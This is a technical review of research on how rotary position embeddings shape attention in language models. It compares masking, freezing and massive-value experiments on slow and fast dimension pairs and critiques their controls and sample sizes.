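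With the copy score, the slow mask eliminates Mistral's recall and the control does no harm. This fits the suspicion well and strengthens the case for slow dimensions, but the explanation was found after the control had failed, and it rests on one seed.

The two rows for Mistral under the quick score are more troubling because they describe the same setting, yet recall in the control is zero in one and 0.585 in the other. The number of heads detected varies between runs, so the two experiments probably masked different heads. If so, the result of a control can depend on which heads are masked, and a single set of control heads is not enough.

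*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* could use 1,000 random sets because it measured each head's effect once and then averaged those effects in different combinations. That wouldn't work here, because masking one head at a time leaves recall at 1.00. A researcher would have to run the model again for every set, but even 20 sets would show how much the control varies.

It is also uncertain which heads do retrieval and how many there are. In Qwen, the sets chosen by the two scores share only about a quarter of their heads, yet masking either set nearly abolishes recall. Perhaps masking the shared heads causes most of this loss, or perhaps many more heads take part in retrieval than either score identifies. Masking only the shared heads, and then only the others, would help distinguish these explanations. In OLMo, Bayram counted 300 to 449 retrieval heads in late checkpoints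 from the main training stage, but 81 to 87 in the finished model. Either the final stage of training removed most of them or the count depends strongly on the detector's settings.

Other work also finds that results depend on the method. Gema and colleagues scored heads by how much their output raises the probability of the right answer, instead of by where they attend. They compared this score with that of Wu and colleagues on questions where the model had to infer the answer from a passage that didn't state it in the same words. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads lowered performance from 0.401 to zero when the heads were chosen by the new score, but only to 0.292 when they were chosen by the older one. A head that matters for copying a passphrase may therefore matter less when the model has to work out what a passage implies.

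Using only one synthetic task is also a problem because some tasks break more easily than others. *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* disabled retrieval heads in three models and tested eight kinds of fact-finding in company filings. Disabling heads chosen for one task usually affected the other tasks in the same model. The disruption caused by disabling a task's heads in one model did not reliably predict the disruption in another, but some of the same tasks collapsed in different models. The passphrase task could be similarly fragile, and a second retrieval task would show whether the slow mask is as harmful elsewhere.

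### Replications

Nobody seems to have published a replication of Bayram's experiments or a reply to them. *Full Attention Strikes Back* offers some indirect support. Its argument also starts from the slow pairs, and its method reduces each query and key in a retrieval head to 16 numbers, which are enough to find over 90 per cent of what the full head would attend to. This shows that long-range retrieval needs few numbers and can work without most positional detail. But the numbers are learned mixtures of all the dimensions before rotation, so the result gives little evidence about which of the original dimensions a model uses.

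A direct replication would take fairly little work or computing power. Bayram worked alone, ran most of the tests on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and released the code and the exact model versions. The most useful additions would be needles at several distances, random sets made of whole pairs, and many sets of control heads chosen with the copy score.

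## Disrupting the largest query and key values

In RoPE models, the largest numbers in queries and keys usually sit in slow pairs, so damaging the slow pairs tends to damage the largest numbers too. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) chose entries by size instead of speed and disrupted the largest one in each vector. The models then failed almost every task that depends on the prompt, but still answered many factual questions. Other researchers had already measured how much models use each pair without perturbing anything, and their measurements help show that we can conclude little from size alone.

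### Measuring contributions without a perturbation

Hong and colleagues split the dot product into one contribution per pair of dimensions. They recorded the five pairs that contributed most for each of many random combinations of query and key in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In most heads these were slow pairs, and the pattern was much the same in versions of the two models extended to 64,000 tokens.

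They then looked at whether slower pairs take over as distance grows. With g_p for the contribution of pair p, they defined a "dominant dimension",

Σ p · e^(g_p) / Σ e^(g_p),

which is an average pair number weighted towards the largest contributions. For each token in 17 prompts, they took the 100 tokens with the highest attention scores and averaged the dominant dimension at each distance. Each head's Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, shows how steadily the dominant dimension rises or falls with distance.

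The measure can be misleading. If pairs 5 and 55 contribute equally and the rest contribute little, the dominant dimension is 30, although pair 30 does almost nothing. The measure also excludes large negative contributions, so it would omit the strongly negative pair in Jonasson's Phi-1 head. And because the correlation uses only ranks, a head whose dominant dimension rose steadily from 50.0 to 50.5 over 4,000 tokens would score a perfect 1.

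Hong and colleagues also plotted the relation for Llama with the rotation removed, and the plot hardly changed up to the training length of about 4,000 tokens. Within that range, the correlation therefore seems to come mainly from what the queries and keys contain, and not directly from the rotation.

To test whether the highly correlated heads matter, Hong and colleagues set the entire output of the top 5 or 10 per cent to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing random heads. They call the selected heads "Positional Heads", but the name does not refer here to heads that attend to a fixed relative position. The table averages their published scores on four question-answering tasks for two models, which use different methods (Self-Extend and CLEX) to read texts longer than those they were trained on.

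| Model | Heads masked | Up to 4,000 tokens | 4,000 to 8,000 | Over 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Extend | None | 36.5 | 31.4 | 29.2 |
| Self-Extend | Random 10% | 32.7 | 27.0 | 18.8 |
| Self-Extend | Top 10% | 26.1 | 13.0 | 7.2 |
| CLEX | None | 29.1 | 26.3 | 20.4 |
| CLEX | Random 10% | 28.6 | 25.2 | 20.8 |
| CLEX | Top 10% | 24.6 | 22.7 | 17.1 |

With Self-Extend, masking the selected heads hurt performance much more than masking random ones, especially in texts over 4,000 tokens. With CLEX, the difference was only about 3 to 4 points at every length, and one task, Qasper, accounted for more than two thirds of it. Masking the top 5 per cent in the CLEX model raised its score on the longest texts of another task from 24.75 to 34.73.

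In a separate test on a Llama-2-7B model extended with YaRN, masking the top heads lowered passkey retrieval about equally at all text lengths. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads are highly sensitive to distance, but a uniform decline fits better with the heads being necessary for retrieval at any distance.

The masking gives no direct evidence about dimensions either, because it removes a head's fast and slow pairs together, along with its values. A head could be important for long texts and also show the correlation without the correlation being why it is important. Testing this would require leaving the heads running and disturbing only the pairs that dominate at long distances.

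### Why long arrows are not enough

Barbero and colleagues judged how much Gemma 7B uses each pair by the lengths of its query and key arrows, because the product of these lengths is the most the pair can add to or subtract from the dot product. They averaged the lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations and the 16 heads of each layer. Slow pairs had long arrows, a pattern that did not appear in the value vectors. The first and last layers also used fast pairs to some extent.

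Long arrows don't guarantee a large contribution. Two arrows of length 10 can contribute at most 100, but they contribute zero if they are perpendicular. Even a contribution of 100 doesn't change the attention weights if every token receives it. Barbero and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether a high attention score reflects a meaningful preference.

One head in Gemma attends to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token of the text, which acts as an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues believe that a band of large values in the slow pairs produces this default.

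Jonasson found an even closer link between size and speed. In Llama-2-7B, 28 per cent of pairs turn too slowly to complete a circle within the model's context of 4,096 tokens. These include all 730 pairs, counted separately for each layer and head, whose average key arrow was longer than 9. Jonasson argues that most of these large pairs act as offsets, keeping their contribution to the score below its starting value throughout the context. Acting as an offset is different from matching a question to its answer, but damage to either function could make a model fail a retrieval task.

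### What Jin and colleagues disrupted

Jin and colleagues first defined a "massive value". For each dimension in a head, they squared its values across all tokens of a text, summed the squares and took the square root. A dimension is massive if the result exceeds five times the average for that head.

They found massive values in the queries and keys of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and other RoPE models, starting in the first layer. These values appeared at similar positions in the list of dimensions across heads. They formed two bands, one in each half of the list, as expected if both members of a pair are large and the program uses rotate-half storage. The main text places the bands in the low-frequency pairs, but the appendix describes the same region as high-frequency. Jonasson's measurements support the main text.

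The value vectors showed no such bands, and neither did models without RoPE, such as GPT-2 and OPT. Jin and colleagues conclude that RoPE causes the concentration. The comparison gives some support for this, but GPT-2 and OPT also differ from Llama and Gemma in training data and other parts of their design.

For every token and head, they replaced the largest entry of the query and of the key with the mean of all entries in the corresponding tensor, the array that holds every token's vectors. They did this only while the model processed the prompt, explaining that disrupting generation as well would have damaged the model's basic ability to produce language. They replaced the largest entry whether or not it passed the fivefold threshold, and its dimension could differ from token to token.

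As a control, they replaced the smallest entries instead, varying the number from 1 to 20 in some runs. In the main comparison, the control changed no score by more than three points. Disrupting the largest entries had these effects, with accuracy in per cent before and after:

| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.3 to 15.1 | 76.9 to 4.0 | 86.6 to 16.1 |
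| Algebra problems (AQUA-RAT) | 63.8 to 16.5 | 53.5 to 9.7 | 56.7 to 19.7 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 94.7 to 1.8 | 95.4 to 11.0 | 96.8 to 6.5 |
| Passkey, up to 128 tokens | 100 to 2 | 100 to 9 | 100 to 9 |
| Passkey, up to 1,024 tokens | 100 to 0 | 100 to 0 | 100 to 0 |
| Facts about cities | 99.7 to 76.4 | 99.4 to 88.2 | 97.7 to 81.5 |
| Facts about sports | 91.0 to 73.5 | 95.0 to 74.5 | 95.0 to 74.0 |
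| Facts about art | 84.0 to 68.0 | 93.5 to 64.0 | 96.0 to 69.5 |
| Facts about technology | 81.0 to 72.0 | 92.5 to 74.9 | 90.0 to 71.0 |
| Facts about celebrities | 92.5 to 82.0 | 95.0 to 73.0 | 93.5 to 71.0 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values are crucial for understanding the prompt ("contextual knowledge") but matter much less for recalling facts stored in the model's weights ("parametric knowledge").

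The gap is real but smaller than the percentages suggest, because the factual questions have true-or-false or yes-or-no answers and guessing would get about half of them right. If accuracy is measured from 50 per cent instead of zero, the disruption still removed a substantial part of each model's factual accuracy: about 38 per cent for Gemma, 45 per cent for Llama and 47 per cent for Qwen.

The film reviews also have two possible answers, yet the disrupted models scored between 2 and 11 per cent. A model that misunderstood the reviews but still answered "positive" or "negative" should have got about half of them right. Sample outputs in the appendix suggest that the models often didn't answer at all. Gemma offered to help brainstorm a film, and Llama wrote what looked like more of a review. In another case, Llama repeated its instructions almost word for word. The models were evidently still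 using some information from the prompt, so the near-zero scores partly measure a failure to follow instructions.

Disrupting the largest entries also raised perplexity, which suggests broader damage. On the film-review task, Llama's perplexity rose from 8.4 to 112.6, but only to 8.9 in the control. Qwen's rose much less, from 8.5 to 14.7, although its accuracy fell just as far as Llama's.

### Sources of knowledge, not distances

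The experiment compares information in the prompt with information in the weights, not distant text with nearby text. The prompt-based tasks fail even when all the relevant text is nearby.

Models need the largest query and key values over a few dozen tokens as well as over thousands. The shortest passkey prompts have at most 128 tokens, and in the paper's example the passkey appears in the last sentence, but all three models still failed at least 91 per cent of the time when these values were disrupted. In another test, models had to compare A with C given two short premises, such as A > B and B > C. Disruption reduced the share of right answers from 0.77 to 0.03 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.59 to 0.12 in Mistral-7B.

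The best evidence for the distinction between information in the prompt and facts stored in the weights comes from a test in which the two conflict. Jin and colleagues told the models, for example, that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. Intact Llama and Qwen gave the geographically correct answer about half the time, and they gave it more often when their largest query and key values were disrupted. General damage would not normally improve accuracy, so the disrupted models had probably lost some of their ability to use the misleading sentence while keeping access to the stored fact.

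This still doesn't show that the largest values have a special role in reading a prompt. Any perturbation that weakened the model's use of earlier sentences could have the same effect, as long as the model could still read the question. Repeating the conflict test with equally harmful perturbations to ordinary dimensions would help distinguish between these explanations.

Answer length may also have affected the results, because the disruption stops when generation begins. Suppose a massive dimension normally adds 3 to every attention score, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. The disruption removes this contribution from the prompt tokens' scores. If the disrupted keys are cached, which seems likely, the scores of generated tokens still include the extra 3 while those of prompt tokens don't. Each generated token's weight would then grow by a factor of e³, or about 20, relative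 to a prompt token's, and the model would attend too much to its own output. If the dimension normally lowered the scores instead, the model would attend too little to its own output.

This problem affects worked solutions and passkeys of many digits, but not one-word answers to factual questions, because the model predicts that one word while it is still processing the prompt. The mismatch can't explain every failure, since the film-review task also mainly requires one word, but it could make long answers look more dependent on massive values than they are. Scoring only the first token of each answer would remove the mismatch.

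Jin and colleagues also compared three ways of storing a model's weights or activations at lower precision. AWQ and SmoothQuant, which protect large values, preserved Llama-3-8B's performance on all the tasks. GPTQ, which does not protect them, lowered the model's mathematics scores to about 75 per cent of their normal level but left factual accuracy largely intact. This agrees with the main result, but the methods differ in other ways, and multi-step mathematics may be more sensitive to small errors than true-or-false questions are.

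### A model without position embeddings

If RoPE produces the massive values, a model that no longer uses RoPE might not need them. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, provide models for testing this. Their method, DroPE, removes the position embeddings after pretraining, then briefly trains the model at its original text length to let it adapt. They report that the model keeps its performance at that length and can also handle longer texts.

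An informal replication of Jin and colleagues' work, posted on an online forum, compared the ordinary Llama-2-7B with its DroPE version, which does not rotate the query and key vectors. On ten short texts, the number of massive query dimensions fell by 39 per cent, from about 1,476 (between one and two for each of the model's 1,024 heads) to 901. The number of massive key dimensions fell by 11 per cent, from 1,497 to 1,332. Most of the massive values therefore remained without rotation, and these must come from weights that the model learned in training.

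The replication then zeroed the massive dimensions in queries and keys. As a control, it zeroed the same number of randomly chosen dimensions, using ten different draws.

| Model | Perplexity, intact | Massive dimensions zeroed | Random dimensions zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B with RoPE | 1.30 | 1,508.5 | 1.31 |
| Llama-2-7B with DroPE | 1.49 | 22.7 | 1.49 |

The replication used the percentage increases in perplexity to calculate that the RoPE model relies 82 times as much on massive values as the DroPE model. That ratio exaggerates the difference because perplexity is the exponential of the loss that models minimise in training. The loss itself rose by 7.06 for RoPE and 2.72 for DroPE, a ratio of 2.6. The DroPE model also had 25 per cent fewer massive dimensions to zero, so the perturbation was smaller.

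Disrupting the massive values should do less damage without rotation because the constant part of the keys cancels in the softmax, as in any NoPE model. In a RoPE model, the contribution of that constant part varies with distance. The DroPE model may therefore tolerate the loss of its massive values partly because of this cancellation, without having learned a new way to retrieve information. Its perplexity still rose fifteenfold, so the massive values' contributions can't all have been constant.

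The author also tried four of the original kinds of task, replacing one large dimension per head with the mean.

| Task | Number of questions | RoPE, before and after | DroPE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about cities | 200 | 89.5 to 57.5 | 79.0 to 88.5 |
| Facts about sports | 100 | 60.0 to 52.0 | 73.0 to 67.0 |
| Film reviews | 100 | 44.0 to 5.0 | 30.0 to 15.0 |
| Passkey | 20 | 100 to 0 | 60 to 60 |

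The author considers the RoPE results a successful replication, with an average relative loss of 94 per cent on prompt-based tasks and 25 per cent on facts. But both factual scores were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On cities, the model kept only about a fifth of its advantage over guessing, and on sports its advantage was small to begin with. The RoPE results therefore show severe damage on both kinds of task and don't support the idea that stored knowledge survives.

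The comparison with DroPE is more interesting, because passkey retrieval stayed at 60 per cent after the same sort of disruption. But a test with only 20 prompts could easily miss a drop of 20 points, and the DroPE model was already failing 40 per cent of the time. Both models scored below 50 per cent on film reviews before any disruption, so that task gives little evidence of whether they understood the text. The test is worth repeating with several hundred prompts and more than one pair of models.

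### A special role or a larger dose

In both experiments, the control matches the main disruption at best in the number of dimensions disrupted, not in the effect on attention scores. Jin and colleagues' control is especially weak because they deliberately chose the entries that matter least to the dot product.

Suppose a head has 128 dimensions, of which 127 follow a standard Gaussian distribution across tokens. To pass the fivefold threshold, the remaining dimension must be about 5.2 times as large as the others. It accounts for about 17 per cent of the vector's average squared length, while the 20 entries closest to zero together account for about 0.17 per cent. Replacing all 20 with a mean near zero changes the vector very little, so the stable control scores don't show that ordinary dimensions are unimportant.

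The gap is similar in the attention score. If the same dimension is 5.2 times as large as the others in both the query and the key, the product of its two values is about 27 times the typical size. A control would have to remove about 27 ordinary dimensions to take as much from the score if their contributions all had the same sign, and more if some cancelled out.

It is unclear which entries the control replaced. The paper's formulas select the largest and smallest entries without taking absolute values. If the experiments followed these formulas literally, the main test would miss large negative values, and the control would replace the most negative entries, some of which could be massive. The paper describes the control as disrupting "non-massive" values, so "smallest" probably means closest to zero, but confirming this would require checking the code.

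In Llama-3-8B, replacing the largest entries with the mean, zero or the minimum lowered mathematics accuracy to 4.0, 1.6 and 2.7 per cent respectively. Jin and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the result is robust. It does show that the failure doesn't depend on using the mean. But it doesn't settle the question of dose, because all three scores are close to zero, where a moderate dose and an enormous one would look the same.

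The prompts were short, and a slow pair hardly rotates over 128 tokens, so removing it would make almost no difference if it contributed equally to every token's score. The collapse therefore suggests that the largest entries normally make some tokens score higher than others, unless it came from replacing different dimensions in different tokens. The largest entries may maintain attention sinks, since the sinks in both Jonasson's Phi-1 head and Llama-2-7B depend heavily on a few dimensions. Losing the sinks could harm every task, especially those that need many steps or a precise answer.

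Some evidence suggests that a dimension's importance doesn't depend only on the size of its values. In Bayram's masking test, zeroing the dimensions with the largest query weights did less harm than zeroing the slowest ones. But weights only roughly indicate the size of the values, and Bayram's test covered 30 heads, whereas Jin and colleagues disrupted every head in the model.

A better test would shrink the largest query and key values gradually, recording both the change in attention scores and the loss of accuracy. It would then disturb ordinary dimensions until the scores changed by the same amount. If accuracy fell equally, the largest values would matter because they supply so much of the score. If accuracy fell much further when the largest values shrank, those values would have a role that ordinary dimensions don't share. Repeating the test with each head's weight on the sink held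 constant would show whether that role is to maintain the sink.

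## Removing the rotation while keeping the dimensions

Zeroing a slow pair deletes two things at once: the pair's contribution to matching a query with a key by content, and any signal it gives about the distance between them. To separate the two, a researcher can leave the pair in place and stop it rotating. If the arrows of the query and key have lengths |q| and |k| and start at an angle φ to each other, the pair adds

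|q| |k| cos(θ_p Δ + φ)

to the dot product. Zeroing replaces this with 0. Stopping the rotation, or freezing the pair, replaces it with |q| |k| cos φ, which depends on what the two tokens are but not on how far apart they are. The masking tests found that models need their slow dimensions. Freezing tests suggest that, at ordinary text lengths, models hardly need those dimensions to rotate.

### How far the slow pairs turn

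In a head with 128 dimensions and a base of 500,000, the 16 slowest dimensions are pairs 56 to 63. Pair 56, the fastest of these, takes about 610,000 tokens to complete a full turn.

| Pair | Wavelength in tokens | Turn over 4,096 tokens | Turn over 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4,443 | 332° | 29.5 full turns |
| 40 | 22,900 | 64° | 5.7 full turns |
| 48 | 118,000 | 12° | 1.1 full turns |
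| 56 | 609,000 | 2.4° | 77° |
| 63 | 2,560,000 | 0.6° | 18° |

If two arrows in pair 56 point the same way before rotation, the pair's contribution falls by only 0.1 per cent over 4,096 tokens. This is the basis of the content explanation of slow pairs, which is that they help a head find the right token wherever it is, without indicating its position.

The same arithmetic limits what we can learn from a freezing test. Over 4,096 tokens, freezing pair 56 changes its contribution by at most 4.2 per cent of |q| |k|, whereas zeroing the pair can remove the whole contribution. Freezing the slowest pairs is therefore almost certain to do no harm in a text of this length, unless the arrows are very long. If |q| |k| were 100, the change could reach 0.37 in the attention score, enough to raise one token's weight relative to another's by 45 per cent. Freezing is a more demanding test in longer texts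 or with somewhat faster pairs.

### Models trained without slow rotation

Barbero and colleagues proposed p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the pairs and leaves the rest unrotated. They argued that even slow pairs eventually turn far enough to spoil a match. They proved that a head with a single rotating pair can't reliably concentrate on a chosen token in a long enough text. At base 10,000, the slowest pair completes about two turns in 128,000 tokens, which they think is why a larger base helped Llama 3 with long texts.

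They trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch on texts of up to 8,000 tokens and measured perplexity on two datasets.

| Rotation | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| Slowest quarter frozen | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Fastest quarter frozen | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Slowest three quarters frozen | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| No pairs rotate | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |

Removing the rotation from the slowest quarter of the dimension pairs did no harm. At base 10,000, the fastest pair in that quarter would have turned 1.3 times in 8,000 tokens, so the change removed a distance signal that the models could have used. Barbero and colleagues describe the result as an improvement, but the gain on FlanV2 is 0.0007. There is only one figure per model, so gaps this small could be due to variation between training runs.

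Freezing the fastest quarter of the pairs also barely hurt performance. The fastest pair still rotating turned about 0.1 radians per token, and a model trained this way can learn to use it to detect neighbouring tokens. These results therefore show which rotations a model can learn to do without, but a model trained with every pair rotating may still depend on them.

### Stopping the rotation after training

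*Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) froze slow pairs in trained models without retraining them, then measured perplexity on 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia text. The angles in the table, derived from each model's base, show roughly how far the fastest frozen pair would have turned over that length.

| Model | Intact | Slowest 10% frozen | Slowest 25% frozen | Slowest 50% frozen |
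|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 2.29 | 2.29 (2°) | 2.29 (12°) | 84.50 (332°) |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.22 | 6.22 (1°) | 6.22 (7°) | 7.46 (235°) |
| Llama-2 7B | 2.54 | 2.58 (60°) | over 100 (235°) | over 100 (6.5 turns) |
| Gemma | 2.52 | 2.70 (60°) | 81.66 (235°) | over 100 (6.5 turns) |
| Phi-3 Small | 2.84 | 46.11 (1°) | 46.36 (7°) | over 100 (235°) |

In the first four models, perplexity didn't change when the frozen pairs would otherwise have turned by 12 degrees or less. It rose slightly at about 60 degrees, and in three of the four models it rose enormously once the angle was most of a full turn.

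The test supports the claim that these models make little use of the slowest dimensions' rotation at this length, which is narrower than Oka and colleagues' conclusion that the dimensions are "only weakly utilized". Freezing a quarter of Llama-3's pairs stops the rotation of 32 dimensions per head but leaves their content in place. When Chiang and Yogatama zeroed as many slow dimensions in the retrieval heads of a closely related Llama model, the model lost most of its accuracy on document questions. The two tests use different measures, and perplexity could miss a retrieval failure, but we'd expect this contrast if slow pairs mainly match content.

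Phi-3 doesn't fit this pattern. Freezing pairs that turn by about one degree raised its perplexity sixteenfold, but more than doubling the number of frozen pairs then hardly changed it. Oka and colleagues suggest that the model's block-sparse attention uses slow rotation effectively. But a turn of one degree changes a pair's contribution by less than 2 per cent of |q| |k|, so unless |q| |k| is very large, a fault in how the intervention was applied to this model seems at least as likely.

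The paper also gives a reason to doubt that content is the full explanation. In each model, Oka and colleagues located a "frequency band", the pair where the arrows are usually longest. If training favoured pairs only because they don't turn, the band should be at the slowest pair, but it was at about pair 43 of 64 in Llama-3 and pair 54 in Llama-2. Over the models' training lengths, these pairs turn about 64 and 106 degrees respectively, which is enough to affect the score.

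Their explanation is that training favours the pair whose cosine varies most over the training length L. That pair makes 0.58 of a turn, which gives the prediction

j* ≈ (d/2) · log_base(L / 3.66).

The formula predicts pair 38 for Llama-3 and pair 49 for Llama-2. The observed bands rotate more slowly than those pairs but considerably faster than the slowest pair. Large slow pairs may therefore match content and also create a broad preference for some distances, as the offset in Jonasson's Phi-1 head did.

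In small models that Oka and colleagues trained on 512-token sequences, the effect of freezing pairs depended heavily on the base. With base 500,000, freezing half of the pairs left perplexity at 19.35. With base 10,000, it raised perplexity from 19.39 to 22.71, and with base 512, freezing only a tenth raised it from 19.58 to 20.18. The effect of freezing the slowest quarter therefore depends on how far those pairs turn in the texts the model reads, so that quarter is not a fixed functional group.

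A pair can also be important while barely turning. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) measured how much each pair could contribute to the difference between two keys' scores in the first layer of Qwen3-8B. Pair 51 accounted for 92 per cent of the total squared amplitude, yet it turns 31 degrees over 32,768 tokens and about 4 degrees over 4,096. Freezing its rotation would be a tiny perturbation in a 4,096-token test, but zeroing the pair could remove most of what distinguishes one key from another in that layer.

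*Probing Rotary Position Embeddings through Frequency Entropy* also tries to reconcile conflicting findings about fast and slow dimensions. It introduces frequency entropy, a measure of how effectively a model uses each rotary frequency, and applies it to Llama-4, where some layers have RoPE and others have no position embedding. The periodic pattern it captures appeared only in the layers with RoPE, which is good evidence that rotation produces the pattern. Weakening the dimensions with extreme entropy caused no statistically significant change in accuracy and slightly improved average perplexity. This suggests that many dimensions are redundant, but the dimensions were chosen by entropy, not speed, so the result doesn't show whether slow pairs carry position or content.

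### Fast pairs in heads that attend by position

The case for a positional role is clearer for fast pairs, because we can construct a head that needs them. To build a previous-token head, Barbero and colleagues give every token the same key. The query is that same vector, with each pair turned by one token's worth of rotation so that it lines up exactly with the key one position back. If the arrows in pair p have length L_p, the dot product at distance Δ is

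Σ L_p² cos(θ_p (Δ − 1)),

which is largest at Δ = 1. Lengthening the arrows widens the gap between this score and the others, so the head can put as much of its weight as we like on the previous token.

The fastest pair alone barely distinguishes the previous token from some tokens further back. With arrows of length 1, it adds 1 at a distance of one token, 0.54 at two, 0.96 at seven and 0.9998 at 45. A second pair that turns 0.316 radians per token separates these distances, because it adds 1 at one token but −0.32 at seven and 0.22 at 45. At base 10,000, the difference between the contributions at one and two tokens is about 70 million times as large in the fastest pair as in the slowest, for arrows of the same length.

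Barbero and colleagues also prove that a head without rotation can't attend specifically to the previous token. If a text repeats one token, the repeated tokens have identical keys, so the head can't give the previous one more attention than the others. In a deep model, earlier layers might make the repeated tokens distinguishable, so the proof applies more to a single head than to a whole network. Gemma 7B's positional heads closely resemble the construction.

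*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* reports a similar mechanism in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper covers heads that gave, on average, at least a tenth of their attention weight to the token a fixed zero to four positions back. Most of these heads kept at least half of that weight in prompts of 6,000 random tokens, so the pattern doesn't depend on meaning. Before rotation, either the queries or the keys of these heads were nearly identical across tokens, with over 90 per cent of their squared length along one direction on average.

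That paper's frequency test, in which the fast pairs mattered most, was a freezing test. It left six pairs from the fastest, middle or slowest third unrotated and recomputed the attention weights. In a head whose keys are all alike, a frozen pair adds the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels it. Freezing a pair in these heads is therefore nearly the same as deleting it, and the test shows fairly directly that the pattern comes from fast rotation.

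### Freezing and deleting fast pairs

Outside positional heads, the two interventions differ. A fast pair's effects on a match roughly average out over distance while it rotates, but once frozen, the pair supports the same matches at every distance. Freezing therefore removes a positional signal and also adds a content signal that the model never learned to use.

Wu, Du and Peng compared both interventions on the same heads and tasks. In their theory, fast pairs let a head distinguish neighbouring positions, but fluctuations from these pairs can reverse which of two keys the head scores higher when only the distance changes. They call this semantic reversal. Weakening fast pairs should therefore help when ranking keys consistently by content matters more, and strengthening them should help when exact positions matter more.

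They chose the 5 per cent of heads whose use of fast pairs varied most across 49 tasks: 58 heads in Qwen3-8B and 52 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A pair counted as fast if it turned at least about four fifths of a circle over the prompt. In Qwen with 8,000 tokens, 35 of the 64 pairs are fast. On tasks where their diagnosis favoured weaker fast pairs, the averages of the published results are as follows.

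| Model | Tasks | Average change, fast pairs frozen | Average change, fast pairs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | −0.5 points | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23 | +2.4 points | 0.0 points |

In these heads and on these tasks, the rotation can apparently be removed from more than half of a head's pairs without lowering average accuracy. However, the heads weren't chosen for attending to a fixed position, and most heads kept the rotation in all their fast pairs.

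One task requires exact position: returning the list item immediately before or after a target. Intact Qwen answered 11 of 36 questions correctly, compared with 5 when fast pairs were frozen and 4 when they were deleted. We'd expect this loss if fast pairs encode local order, although the task had ranked in the diagnosis among those most in need of weaker fast pairs. But when Wu, Du and Peng froze fast pairs in twice as many heads, Qwen got 9 right. A real effect would usually grow as more heads are frozen, so 36 questions are too few to establish whether the loss is real.

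The paper's largest gains have the same weakness. They are 20 points for Qwen (5 more correct answers out of 25) and 25 points for Llama (3 more out of 12). These are the best results from several settings, and Wu, Du and Peng acknowledge that they did not check them on new examples. Some of the losses are too large to be chance. Doubling the fast pairs' contribution in Llama's 52 heads lowered accuracy on one retrieval task from 83 to 5 per cent, but the same change in Qwen's 58 heads raised it from 96 to 97. Strong fast pairs can evidently ruin retrieval, but how strong they must be depends on the model.

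### Position and content as separate roles

In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) define the two roles without referring to speed. A head acts positionally if its scores stay at the same positions when the earlier tokens are swapped, and symbolically if the scores move with the tokens. They prove that a head can do both only if it gives all earlier tokens the same score.

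To measure this in Gemma-2-2b-it, they wrote prompts with 256 statements about which colour a person likes, then swapped statements and compared the attention before and after. They also calculated what each rotary pair would do on its own. Slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast pairs behaved positionally. The very fastest pairs often scored highly on both measures, which means their attention was nearly uniform. These pairs did little to select a token in this task, so a test that masked them could find no loss even though somewhat slower pairs were using position.

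Urrutia and colleagues then trained a one-head transformer with a single rotary pair on two tasks. In the index task, the model receives a list and a number and must return the item at that position. In the retrieval task, it must find an earlier copy of a symbol and return the number attached to it. Slow pairs were unsuitable for the index task, and fast pairs were unsuitable for the retrieval task. The masking tests lacked this two-way pattern, but the pattern separates position from content rather than near from far. Because the results come from tiny models trained with different pairs, they show what a pair can support rather than what it does in a large model.

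The successful index model worked much like the previous-token construction. Its keys pointed in one direction, and the query's angle encoded the position to read. The pair mustn't make more than one full turn over the list, or two positions will look alike. A list of 4,096 tokens therefore needs a wavelength of at least 4,096, which at base 500,000 means pair 32 or slower. So reading a far position can require a fairly slow pair for purely positional reasons.

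Many tasks require attention to use both content and position. When Urrutia and colleagues tested a task that asks for the number attached to the last occurrence of a repeated symbol, a single pair of dimensions failed. Two pairs succeeded if one didn't rotate and the other didn't rotate too fast. The non-rotating pair could find the symbol, and the rotating pair could choose between its occurrences. p-RoPE also combines rotating and non-rotating pairs, on a larger scale.

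### How training data changes the roles

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) argue in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* that training favours pairs that suit the distances over which the data contain useful information. They reject a fixed division in which fast pairs carry position and slow pairs carry meaning, and point out that a slow pair still changes the score with distance, only gradually.

The average of |q|² |k|² measures how much the model uses a pair. In an untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, use was almost equal across pairs. After training, it was concentrated in slowly rotating pairs, and the pattern was similar for general instructions and school mathematics.

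To change the data while keeping the task the same, they trained two-layer models on sequences of 4,096 noisy numbers, divided into blocks. The numbers in each block shared an underlying value, and the model always had to return the number 16 positions back. As the blocks grew from 32 to 2,048 tokens, the average frequency in use fell in inverse proportion to block length, with a fitted constant of 3.02.

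Their theory predicts π, because if useful information extends over W tokens, the pair that best separates those distances without ambiguity makes half a turn over W and so has a frequency of π/W. Half a turn is close to the 0.58 of a turn in Oka and colleagues' formula, although the two derivations start from different assumptions. The requested number was always 16 positions back, so the shift towards slow pairs can't have come from having to retrieve a more distant token.

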